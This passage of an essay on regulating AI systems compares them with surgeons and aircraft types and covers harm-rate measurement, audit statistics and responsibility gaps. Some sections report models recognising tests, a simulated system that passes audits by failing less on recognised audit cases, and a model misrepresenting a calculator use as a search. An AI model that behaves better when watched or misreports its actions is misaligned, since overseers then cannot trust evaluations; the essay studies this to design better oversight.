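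This argument is strong for driverless taxis, because cameras record each crash, the company's name is on the car, and the company can keep the fleet off the road while it makes a repair. The argument is weaker for less visible software. A patient may never learn that a program misread their scan, so companies may never face the bad publicity that Masley expects to discipline them. Another of Masley's readers observed that punishment is public, whereas outsiders cannot confirm what a company has done to its software. Masley shows that developers have great control over their systems, but the public can hold developers to account only if someone outside the company can inspect the records and order a repair.

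### Identical copies, large caseloads and no livelihood

Suppose 1,000 practitioners share the 100,000 cases from the earlier example, and each injures 1 patient in 2,000. If one practitioner becomes three times as dangerous, the expected total rises from 50 injuries to 50.1. If an update makes the AI system three times as dangerous, the total rises to 150, because every copy has the same fault. Masley imagines a company that finds a few of its 20 million representatives giving terrible advice and replaces them all. With software, the other copies would have been just as likely to give that advice to the same people.

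Copies of the same software share faults, which is a reason to act faster than a hospital would against one surgeon. Shared faults also make second opinions less useful. A colleague may notice a surgeon's misjudgement, but a second copy of the software will tend to repeat the first copy's mistake.

The size of the caseload also favours a stricter standard for software. In 100 cases, a practitioner who became three times as dangerous would injure 0.15 people on average instead of 0.05, and no audit could detect the change. In 100,000 cases, the average would rise from 50 injuries to 150, an increase of about 14 standard deviations, which is far too large to be bad luck. Surgical audits are cautious largely because surgeons do so few operations. A developer with that many cases has little claim to the same caution, provided someone counts the injuries.

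Repairs are also easier to distribute. A hospital would have to retrain 1,000 practitioners one by one, while a developer can correct every copy overnight, so regulators can reasonably demand a quicker repair. But a bad repair would also reach everyone, which is a reason to test it on fewer cases first. If the developer tried the dangerous update on 5,000 cases, it would expect to injure seven or eight people instead of 150. Regulators should therefore want developers to restrict the software quickly, then release the repair gradually.

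Doctors and pilots get notice, hearings and appeals partly because losing a licence can ruin them. Software has no livelihood to lose, and although its developer has money at stake, that is a poor reason to leave patients at risk during a long dispute. A regulator could fairly require the developer to prove that a suspect system is safe, even though the regulator would have to prove that a surgeon is unfit.

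A better reason to hesitate before withdrawing a system is that patients may depend on it. In a district with no pathologist, withdrawing a tool that reads biopsies could leave cancers undiagnosed. Automatic withdrawal would also give developers a reason not to look for faults, which is the problem aviation had with pilots who feared punishment. Software should therefore not get the presumption made in a surgeon's favour, but developers who report faults promptly should keep some protection.

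### Retraining as remediation

Masley compares retraining a model to neurosurgery that permanently cures bad behaviour. Developers cannot yet count on such a cure.

A surgeon who has cut the wrong duct can explain the mistake, retrain and operate under supervision. The explanation matters because a surgeon who understands the error is more likely to recognise the same danger in a different patient. A chatbot can apologise in one conversation without any change in how it handles the next, so the explanation has to come from its engineers. They should be able to say what caused the fault and why the fix should also work in cases they did not test.

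Developers can greatly reduce harmful behaviour, but newer models are not always safer. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, compared successive OpenAI models. The rate of delusional behaviour was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. A deployer that moved from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o would therefore have increased the rate. Behaviour that facilitated harm fell from a few per cent to below 1%.

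*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct became less common in five families and more common in four, with increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. A regulator therefore should not accept a newer version as proof that the misconduct has been fixed. The newer models were general upgrades, so the results do not show whether repairs aimed at the misconduct would work.

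A system can also change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with delusions or conspiracy theories in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. When they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same programming interface and under the same model name, its behaviour had completely reversed. A regulator who approved the system based on one of those tests would have had no evidence about the system in use at the time of the other.

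Some apparent changes in a model's behavior may be due to chance. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next, and suggested that the provider had silently changed something. But a model's answers often vary without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which the same version of a model gave conflicting answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question. A single test result after a repair is therefore weak evidence of whether the repair worked.

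Deployers can accidentally undo a developer's repair to a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on their own examples. Many do this to adapt the model to their work. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmless material, including mathematics, computer code and medical text, and measured how often they then refused harmful requests. The models' safety behaviour often changed, and the size of the change depended on both the model and the material. A hospital that fine-tunes a repaired model therefore needs to test its own version rather than rely on the developer's results.

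### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Surgeons may take more care than usual when supervised, and tests can also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. The best recent evidence comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate in the model's real conversations after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

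When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 54%, little better than chance. This suggests that the obvious check on a repair, retesting the model on the prompts that exposed the fault, is a poor guide to whether the fault will become rarer in use.

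The newer method also has serious weaknesses. Its predictions for GPT-5.4 were better than a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. This fault first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the fault had nearly disappeared. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove. Rare disasters are harder to predict, because a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

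Models can also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2, it identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, though recognition alone does not prove that it does. A developer cannot rule this out by checking whether the model mentions being tested, because a model may be aware of a test without saying so, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges.

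Test results also depend on how testers reach the model. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the programming interface, which most researchers use, as in the public ChatGPT service. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so no simple correction would convert one result into the other. In the public service, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. This is good evidence of a real improvement, although the whole study had only 56 conversations.

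A good retest result can justify returning a repaired system to limited use, just as a competence assessment can justify returning a surgeon to limited practice. Lifting the remaining restrictions should depend on the system's record with real users.

### Responsibility gaps

Retraining may prevent future injuries, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, is to blame for an injury that has already happened. Some philosophers think there may be no one to blame.

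Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This rule assumes that the responsible person had control. But nobody writes a learning system's behaviour line by line, and its makers cannot read what it has learned or foresee everything it will do. Matthias concluded that it is unjust to blame them for actions they could not sufficiently control. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

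One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. If it wrongly tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, Matthias thought the programmer was not responsible, because the programmer had made the safer choice and disclosed the program's limits. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the program's purpose, since it is meant for places that have no expert.

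Matthias dismissed in a footnote the idea that knowing the error rate would help, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That is true for the one healthy patient, but it overlooks the decision to use the program. A company that expects its system to injure 50 of the next 100,000 people cannot predict which 50, but a hospital that ignores an alarm about a surgeon cannot predict which patients will die either, and it is still responsible for letting the surgeon continue.

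Sparrow considered an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that if the designers warned that it might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. But the more the weapon makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the commander, and the weapon cannot be punished. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to be in control but is too young to be responsible. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

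He accepted, however, that weapons that are independent only in being somewhat unpredictable are like long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows some shells will miss and is responsible for the people they kill. A deployer that knows an AI system's harm rate is in much the same position.

Königs (2022) argued in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a machine's independence does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice, which I think is the most useful reply for regulators. An engineer who releases an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the danger is to blame if it hurts someone, even though she could not control what it did, because she failed to take reasonable care. People who build and use AI therefore still have a reason to take care. Königs left open whether responsibility gaps exist, but asked those who believe in them to say when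 a careful person would escape blame only because the machine was autonomous.

Knowing a system's harm rate makes its developer's accountability even more like a surgeon's. A developer that knows the rate and skips reasonable precautions is at least negligent. If it has taken every reasonable precaution and the system still injures a few people, there may be nobody to blame, just as nobody is to blame for most deaths after bypass surgery.

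Those people may still need compensation. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), thought this fairly easy to solve, because the law can make companies pay without proof of fault or set up an insurance fund. He was more worried about the desire to see a guilty person punished. Psychological research suggests that this desire is strong. Fines on companies tend not to satisfy it, as the anger at individual bankers after the 2008 financial crisis showed. If no one deserves punishment, people may find a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

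Danaher considered making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. This would encourage caution, but it could also punish people for things they did not know about. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A manager who has seen the harm rate cannot claim ignorance, so the case for command responsibility is strongest when the company has measured the rate and reported it to senior managers.

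Danaher's later paper *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whatever the choice, and handing the decision to a machine could spare the doctor that burden. The argument applies to few of the harms that regulators worry about, because a misread scan or an avoidable crash is a failure rather than a forced choice between terrible options.

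### Practitioner or aircraft type

Rules for aircraft types are the better model for deciding when to restrict or withdraw an AI system, because every copy has the same faults. Rules for practitioners are still useful for judging what the system should have done in a particular case.

A driving system fits the aircraft model most closely. It has one main task, its developer usually knows which version each car is running, and a regulator can restrict the whole fleet to certain roads or weather. Giving penalty points to individual cars would serve no purpose, since a car with three collisions drives no worse than the others unless its hardware is faulty. Investigators can still ask whether a careful human would have avoided a crash. If so, they have probably found a fault worth repairing, even when the fleet's harm rate is lower than human drivers'.

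A diagnostic tool is more like an engine than an aircraft, because a doctor can often catch its error before it harms the patient. The doctor is a safeguard only if the two fail independently, and a doctor who has come to trust the tool may accept its mistakes. Results also depend on the hospital's patients, scanners and staff. The developer should therefore answer for the design across all hospitals, while each hospital should treat the tool somewhat like a newly appointed surgeon, checking its readings of the first few hundred scans and limiting the kinds it may read. Poor results suggest a local problem if they occur at one hospital and a design fault if they occur at many.

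Chatbots fit neither the surgical nor the aviation model well. The same system may suggest a recipe and then advise someone about an overdose. Developers change it often, harm can build up over a long conversation, and the developer may never learn what happened to the user. The aviation model needs a stable design, so developers should give each version a fixed name and treat a substantial update like a modified aircraft, which needs new evidence of safety.

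The practitioner's standard is more useful for chatbots than for the other two because chatbots' harm rates are often unknown. Reviewers can read a conversation the way hospital peer reviewers read a surgeon's notes, and ask whether a competent counsellor would have kept encouraging a user who was losing touch with reality. A developer can fairly argue that it sells a general product and never offered counselling if it could not have foreseen this use, but not once it knows that many people use the chatbot this way. If the reviewers find a serious failure, the developer should search other conversations for the same fault and restrict every copy of the chatbot until it has fixed the fault.

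## Measuring an AI system's harm rate and detecting a rise

Reading a chatbot's conversations can show that it failed someone, but not how often it injures people. Measuring that rate requires finding the injuries and counting the uses, which is rare even in medicine. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 systematic review, found that only two of 11 studies had planned in advance how to monitor harm to patients.

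A trial in Kenya shows what measuring an AI system's harm rate involves. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read their notes during the consultation and flagged problems in yellow or red. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

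### From injuries to a rate

The researchers first had to define harm. They recorded a *treatment failure* if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. About 2% of patients had a treatment failure, but only about 0.3% were hospitalized or died. The harm rate for the same clinics could therefore be about six times as high under the broader definition.

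A harm rate also requires a count of uses, which the trial took from the clinics' electronic records. Regulators often lack this count. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions to 823 AI devices on the American market. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Those devices may be dangerous, widely used, or made by companies that report problems conscientiously, and nobody can tell which without knowing how often people use them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence on medical AI and found no overall estimate of harm based on a count of uses.

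The unit of use also has to suit the harm. If a chatbot seriously harms someone in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a typical user has 100 conversations a year, the developer could truthfully publish either that rate or a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 per user.

Many injuries go unreported, so a developer has to look for them. In Kenya, research assistants phoned every patient 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing whether the officer had used AI, and lost touch with only 90. Waiting for reports finds far fewer injuries. The US health department's inspector general found that hospitals had failed to record 49% of 299 harm events among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff often did not regard the events as harm because their hospitals defined it narrowly, according to the inspector general's own summary, *Hospitals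 Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. These patients were in hospital beds, so an AI developer will probably miss more.

A developer can estimate how many injuries go unreported by following up a random sample of cases. Suppose hospitals report 25 injuries from the 100,000 cases in the earlier example, and researchers contact the patients in 10,000 randomly chosen cases and find 5 injuries. That suggests 50 injuries in all, twice the number reported. Because the sample contains only five injuries, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 117.

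Someone must also decide whether the system caused each injury. Babic and colleagues found two reports filed as deaths, both involving users of a blood glucose monitor, but neither gave any reason to blame the device. In the Kenyan trial, two doctors reviewed each suspected treatment failure without seeing the AI's advice, and a third settled disagreements. Doctors can't always know how a patient would have fared with different advice. Random assignment lets researchers compare the two groups without determining the cause of each injury, but the comparison shows only the net effect. If the AI injured 20 patients and saved 25 others from injury, the comparison would show only that there were five fewer injuries.

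The trial also shows why case difficulty matters. Treatment failed for slightly more of the patients whose officers had AI advice (2.2%) than of the others (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result shows a clear difference. The groups were also unevenly spread across the clinics, with 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other at one clinic, and 90 and 585 at another. If some clinics see sicker people, the raw percentages partly compare clinics, which may be why the adjustment changed the direction of the result.

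Finally, a harm rate applies only to the version of the system that was measured. Agweyu and colleagues used a single release of GPT-4o with fixed settings and instructions. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, a paper on AI regulation, deVadoss (2026) proposes tying any claim about a failure rate to the exact model, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits. If the deployer changes one of them, the old claim no longer automatically holds. This rule is demanding for software that developers update often, because the rate has to be measured again after each update.

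### Harmful advice and harmed patients

An earlier study at the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured an error rate. A panel of physicians read the records of 1,469 consultations from mid-2024, when the clinics used an earlier version of the tool. The physicians judged that 115 of the AI's responses, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful recommendations. Officers wholly or partly adopted 67 of them in their final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

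A regulator would be badly wrong to treat the 7.8% as a harm rate. The finding of no harm is also uncertain, because the researchers worked from records and did not contact patients, so they could have missed someone who got worse and went elsewhere. A count of the AI's mistakes would also leave out the 118 consultations in which it wholly or partly removed a risk from the officer's own notes.

Even the error rate depended on who rated the responses. The physicians rated 37 responses as major safety concerns, and one physician accounted for 10 of these. When the researchers reviewed the 37 again, they found that many were judgement calls. In most, the AI had endorsed or failed to correct something already in the officer's notes, rather than introducing a new danger.

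### What a clean record can prove

A system that injures nobody in n cases may still have a harm rate above zero. If its true rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *exact binomial upper bound*, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

According to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to support a harm rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, it takes 29,956 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

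The *rule of three* is a shortcut that gives almost the same answer. With no injuries in n cases, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 30,000 cases without an injury support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule when nobody in a trial had a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. The regulators advise against estimating frequencies from voluntary reports.

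If some people were injured, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many injuries or fewer is 5%. With one injury, the bound is about 4.7/n, so a developer needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. For the system with 50 injuries in 100,000 cases, it is about 63 per 100,000.

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious harm to the AI among 4,693 patients. The rule of three gives an upper confidence limit of about 1 in 1,600 for the rate of such harm. A system that seriously injured 1 patient in 2,000 would have about a 1 in 10 chance of causing no serious injuries in a trial of this size. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could not detect rare harms, and report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

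The bound is also valid only under conditions that developers can easily break. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the formula for software that detects AI-written text, requires the auditor to choose the number of cases before seeing any results. A developer that stops testing whenever the record looks good will get a bound that is too low. The cases must also be independent, so 30,000 conversations with 300 people are much weaker evidence than 30,000 conversations with 30,000 different people.

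*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on medical research methods, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none. If follow-up catches only half of all injuries, 30,000 cases with no reported harm support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. If the developer also updated the system nine times during that period, each of the ten versions has about 3,000 cases, enough to support a claim that its rate is below 1 in 500.

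The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from tests before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a developer says that its new model gives harmful answers to 1 request in 200, down from 1 in 100. If the model gives no harmful answers on the test, that is good evidence for the claim, because this result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. If the claimed improvement is from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the same result is almost no evidence, because it has a 77% chance at the lower rate and a 59% chance at the higher one. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common kinds of harmful output but far too small for rare catastrophic ones. For the rarest, no practical number of fixed prompts would be enough, and developers need other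 evidence, such as skilled testers whose attacks usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against safe ones.

### Why surgical alarms misfire on a million cases

Surgical audits have too few cases, but a widely used AI system can have so many that the surgical limits trigger an alarm for a very small rise in harm. Suppose a system handles a million cases with an expected harm rate of 2%. The expected number of injuries is 20,000, with a standard deviation of 140 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). A limit three standard deviations above the expected number allows 420 extra injuries, so any rate above 2.042% triggers an alarm. For the surgeon with 300 operations, an alarm began at 4.7%.

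An extra 420 injuries would matter if the system had caused them, but the comparison is now reliable only if the risk model predicts the expected rate almost perfectly. If the patients were slightly sicker than the model assumed, and the right expected rate was 2.05%, a rate of 2.042% would not be an excess. With 300 operations, an error that small would be much smaller than the variation due to chance.

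HQIP's statisticians pointed to a remedy other researchers had proposed, which sets separate thresholds for evidence of danger and evidence of safety. A regulator first decides how large a rise would matter in practice, say from 2% to 2.2%. It then treats a rate more than three standard deviations above 2.2% as evidence of danger, and a rate more than three below it as evidence of safety. If the rate falls between these thresholds, the regulator needs more data.

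| Cases | Surgical alarm above | Evidence of danger above | Evidence of safety below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.42% | 2.64% | 1.76% |
| 100,000 | 2.13% | 2.34% | 2.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.04% | 2.24% | 2.16% |

With a million cases, a system with a harm rate of 2.1% would trigger the surgical alarm, but under the second test the same result would be good evidence that the rate has not risen by an amount that matters. With 10,000 cases, a system performing exactly as expected, at 2%, would not trigger the alarm, but the second test could not show that it was safe.

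### A running score that detects a rise

Both tests look back over a fixed batch of cases, as a funnel plot does. If a faulty update arrives halfway through the year, the good results from earlier months dilute the rise in harm. Steiner and Woodall (2016) warned in *Debate* that combining surgical results over time in this way can delay detection of a decline in a surgeon's work. They recommended a *risk-adjusted CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which updates a score after every case.

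Steiner, Cook and Farewell (2001), in *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes*, had introduced the method for heart surgery. The score starts at zero. After each case, the auditor adds a number w and resets any negative total to zero:

new score = max(0, old score + w)

The size of w depends on the patient's predicted risk p and on R, the increase in the odds of harm that the auditor wants to detect. (The odds are p / (1 − p), and R is 2 for a doubling.) Using natural logarithms:

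- w = log(R / (1 − p + R × p)) if the patient is harmed
- w = log(1 / (1 − p + R × p)) if the patient is not harmed

An injury raises the score, and raises it more if the case looked safe. A good outcome lowers it. In Steiner and colleagues' example of newborn babies, if a baby with a 1.8% risk of death dies, the score rises by 0.68, and if the baby survives, it falls by 0.02. For a baby with a 46% risk, the score rises by 0.31 or falls by 0.38. When the score passes a set level, the chart signals and the hospital investigates.

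In the following run, an AI system has a 2% risk of harm in routine cases and a 20% risk in difficult ones. R is 2, and the chart signals when its value exceeds 2.

| Case | Type | Harm? | w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine | No | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | Routine | Yes | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Difficult | No | −0.18 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Routine | No | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| 5 | Difficult | Yes | +0.51 | 0.98 |
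| 6 | Routine | Yes | +0.67 | 1.65 |
| 7 | Routine | No | −0.02 | 1.63 |
| 8 | Routine | Yes | +0.67 | 2.30: signal |

The total can't go below zero, so in case 1 it went to zero instead of −0.02. Without that rule, years of good results could push the total far below zero, and after a dangerous update it would have to climb back up before anyone noticed the problem.

Steiner and colleagues demonstrated the advantage on 230 heart operations in which 15 babies died. With the operations in random order, the chart gave no signal. They then moved all nine deaths after the hundredth operation into operations 101 to 150. The total was still 15, so an audit of the whole batch would have given the same result, but the chart signalled at around the 115th patient.

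A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing has changed, because the auditor never stops adding cases. The height of the limit determines how often. For a system with only routine cases, a limit of 2 gives a false alarm about once every 1,000 cases on average and detects a doubling of the odds after about 180. That may suit a surgeon, but a system with a million cases a year would have roughly 1,000 false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 10 reduces them to about one every 5 million cases, and the chart still detects a doubling after about 1,250 cases, which such a system handles in half a day.

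The chart also avoids most of the trivial alarms that a surgical limit would raise. When the chart is set to detect a doubling, its score tends to fall as long as the harm rate is below about 2.9%, so a rate of 2.042% would rarely trigger an alarm. But the chart would take far longer to detect a steady rise to 2.5% than a doubling. A developer that cares about smaller rises needs a second chart with a lower R.

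### Checking the results every day

Repeating an ordinary statistical test also makes false alarms more likely. A developer that tests each month's cases separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing less often would reduce that chance but would leave a dangerous system running for longer.

Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often anyone checks the data. Many use *e-values*. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that an AI system's harm rate is higher than 2%. Each injury multiplies the gambler's money by 1.96, and each harmless case multiplies it by 0.98. If the rate is 2%, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches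 £20 is at most 1 in 20. A regulator can therefore check the total every hour for years and act when it reaches £20, with no more than a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm.

The CUSUM's scores are the logarithms of these multipliers, but the gambler does not reset losses to zero. After 1,000 ordinary cases with 20 injuries, the £1 has shrunk to about a quarter of a penny. If the odds of harm then double, the gambler needs about 1,200 cases to reach £20, compared with about 400 for someone who had just started. Statisticians reduce this delay by starting new bets at intervals. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit-risk models, uses this method.

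A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to the estimated rate. After every case, it gives a range for the true harm rate, and there is a 95% chance that all of the ranges, from the first case to the last, contain the true rate. This guarantee makes the ranges wider than ordinary confidence intervals. They suit the two thresholds because a regulator could restrict a system as soon as the whole range lies above 2.2%, without setting a decision date in advance.

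These guarantees hold only if the data behave as the test assumes. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used such a test to monitor software that corrects forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. The test assumes that the order of the readings carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On real data that had not been tampered with, all 135 runs raised an alarm, when at most about 7 were expected to. Each alarm also made the software adjust itself, which in one case made a forecasting error 12 times as large. Han and Qu recommend trying any such monitor on data without a known fault before relying on it. For medical AI, a winter with sicker patients could set off an alarm in the same way if the risk adjustment missed the change.

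A bigger obstacle is that injuries take time to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) addresses systems whose true outcomes arrive late, as they do in most of medicine. If researchers follow patients for 14 days, as in Kenya, a system with a million cases a year will handle another 38,000 before the first results are complete. If the odds of injury doubled from 2%, more than 700 extra people would be injured in that time, even though the chart needs only half a day's cases to detect the change. Phoning patients sooner would protect more of them than a better statistical test. The developer can also watch for quicker signs, such as harmful recommendations or doctors overruling the system, although these measure errors rather than injuries.

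### Audits that the system cannot recognise

All these methods assume that the cases an auditor examines resemble ordinary use, but AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. deVadoss therefore proposes that auditors draw their cases from real use. An independent auditor randomly chooses which future cases to examine, for example the 17th and the 203rd, and publishes the list in encrypted form. The system handles every case with no information about which ones were chosen. Afterwards the auditor judges the chosen cases and reveals the list, so anyone can confirm that the auditor did not swap cases after seeing the results.

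In a simulation by deVadoss, the regulator allows a failure rate of up to 5%, and a system passes if it fails no more than 11 of 400 audited cases. One system has a true failure rate of 6%, so it should not pass. If it recognises every audit case and fails 60% less often on those, it passes 74% of the time. If it recognises half of them, it passes 9% of the time, and if the sample is secret and it recognises none, it passes 0.2% of the time. All of the paper's numerical evidence is synthetic, so it shows how much this cheating would affect an audit but not how often real AI systems cheat.

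A secret sample is useful only if the people who judge the cases don't answer to the deployer, the system can't detect when it is being checked, and an auditor can find out afterwards whether the system failed. The last condition is easy to meet for a misread scan followed by a biopsy, but hard to meet for a conversation with an anonymous user.

When an auditor draws test cases to match the deployer's own description of the work, the deployer can also get an easier audit by overstating the share of easy cases. In deVadoss's simulations, deployers whose systems should have failed passed 46% of the time when they could do this freely, and 0.2% when they described their work honestly. The proposed remedy is a penalty that grows with the gap between the description and the cases that actually arrive. A moderate penalty removed nearly all the false passes, though it never made every deployer completely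 honest.

A developer whose system fails an audit can change it and try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. In simulations of 24 successive audits, in which about 30% of the systems had a failure rate exactly at the limit, at least one of these passed in 23% of the runs. Halving the permitted chance of a false pass with each successive audit cut this to 1%, but it made the later audits so strict that only 21% of good systems passed overall, compared with 94% under the ordinary rule. A regulator that allows repeat audits therefore has to balance the risk of passing systems that should fail against the risk of failing good ones.

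A system can pass even an honest audit while failing a small group badly. deVadoss considers a system that fails 15% of the time, three times the limit, for a group that makes up 1% of users. It fails 2% of the time for everyone else, so its overall failure rate is 2.13%. An audit of 400 cases passes this system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it almost every time. The larger audit passes it more often because it measures the average more precisely, and the average is below the limit. The smaller audit includes only about four people from the group, too few to estimate their failure rate reliably.

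To have an 80% chance of confirming that the system meets the limit for a group it serves well, the auditor needs 312 cases from that group. If the auditor samples users at random, that takes 31,200 cases for a group that is 1% of users and 6,240 for a group that is 5%. An auditor who can identify the group's members beforehand could sample the 312 cases directly, but people with an undiagnosed illness or users who are losing touch with reality often can't be identified beforehand. Rare injuries require many more cases. To support a claim that the harm rate for the 1% group is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 harm-free cases from its members, or about 3 million cases drawn at random.

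## Choosing the harm rate at which an AI system must stop

An audit can show whether a system's harm rate is above or below a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit, and the same system can pass under one reasonable limit and fail under another.

### Five limits for one system

Suppose the system with 50 injuries in 100,000 cases reads emergency scans. Practitioners would injure 80 patients on average in the same number of cases. The four-fifths of them who are careful and competent would injure 45 per 100,000 cases, while the rest, who are often tired or careless, would injure 220. There are too few practitioners to read every scan promptly, so stopping the system would cause delays that bring the total to 120 injuries.

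A regulator could hold the system to any of five limits. The table also gives the verdicts after a repair lowers the rate to 30 and after a bad update raises it to 100.

| Rule | Limit per 100,000 | Rate of 50 | Rate of 30 | Rate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as safe as the average practitioner | 20 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Fixed ceiling | 40 | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| No worse than a careful and competent practitioner | 45 | Stop | Continue | Stop |
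| No worse than the average practitioner | 80 | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| No worse than the real fallback | 120 | Continue | Continue | Continue |

At a rate of 50 injuries per 100,000 cases, three of the five rules stop the system, although stopping it leads to 70 more injuries per 100,000 cases. The main defence of those rules is that the threat of withdrawal makes developers repair their systems sooner. If the system handles 100,000 cases a year, withdrawing it for a month causes about six extra injuries. To offset those injuries, a repair that cut the rate from 50 to 30 would have to arrive three and a half months earlier.

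Supporters of driverless cars usually compare them with the average driver. An average includes the harm done by people who should not be driving, or practising medicine, at all. A medical AI system can therefore be safer than the average practitioner but more dangerous than four in five, and a patient who would otherwise have had a careful practitioner is worse off with it.

Comparing the system with careful and competent practitioners avoids this problem, and applies something like the negligence standard to a rate instead of a single case. But the harm rate of these practitioners is harder to measure. If auditors pick the practitioners with the best results, they will include some who were merely lucky and set the limit too low. They would have to pick practitioners by their conduct, such as whether they were rested and followed the protocol, and only then count the injuries.

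Requiring the system to be safer by a set factor leaves a margin for measurement error, but the choice of factor is somewhat arbitrary. This system could continue under a factor of 1.5 but would have to stop under a factor of 2.

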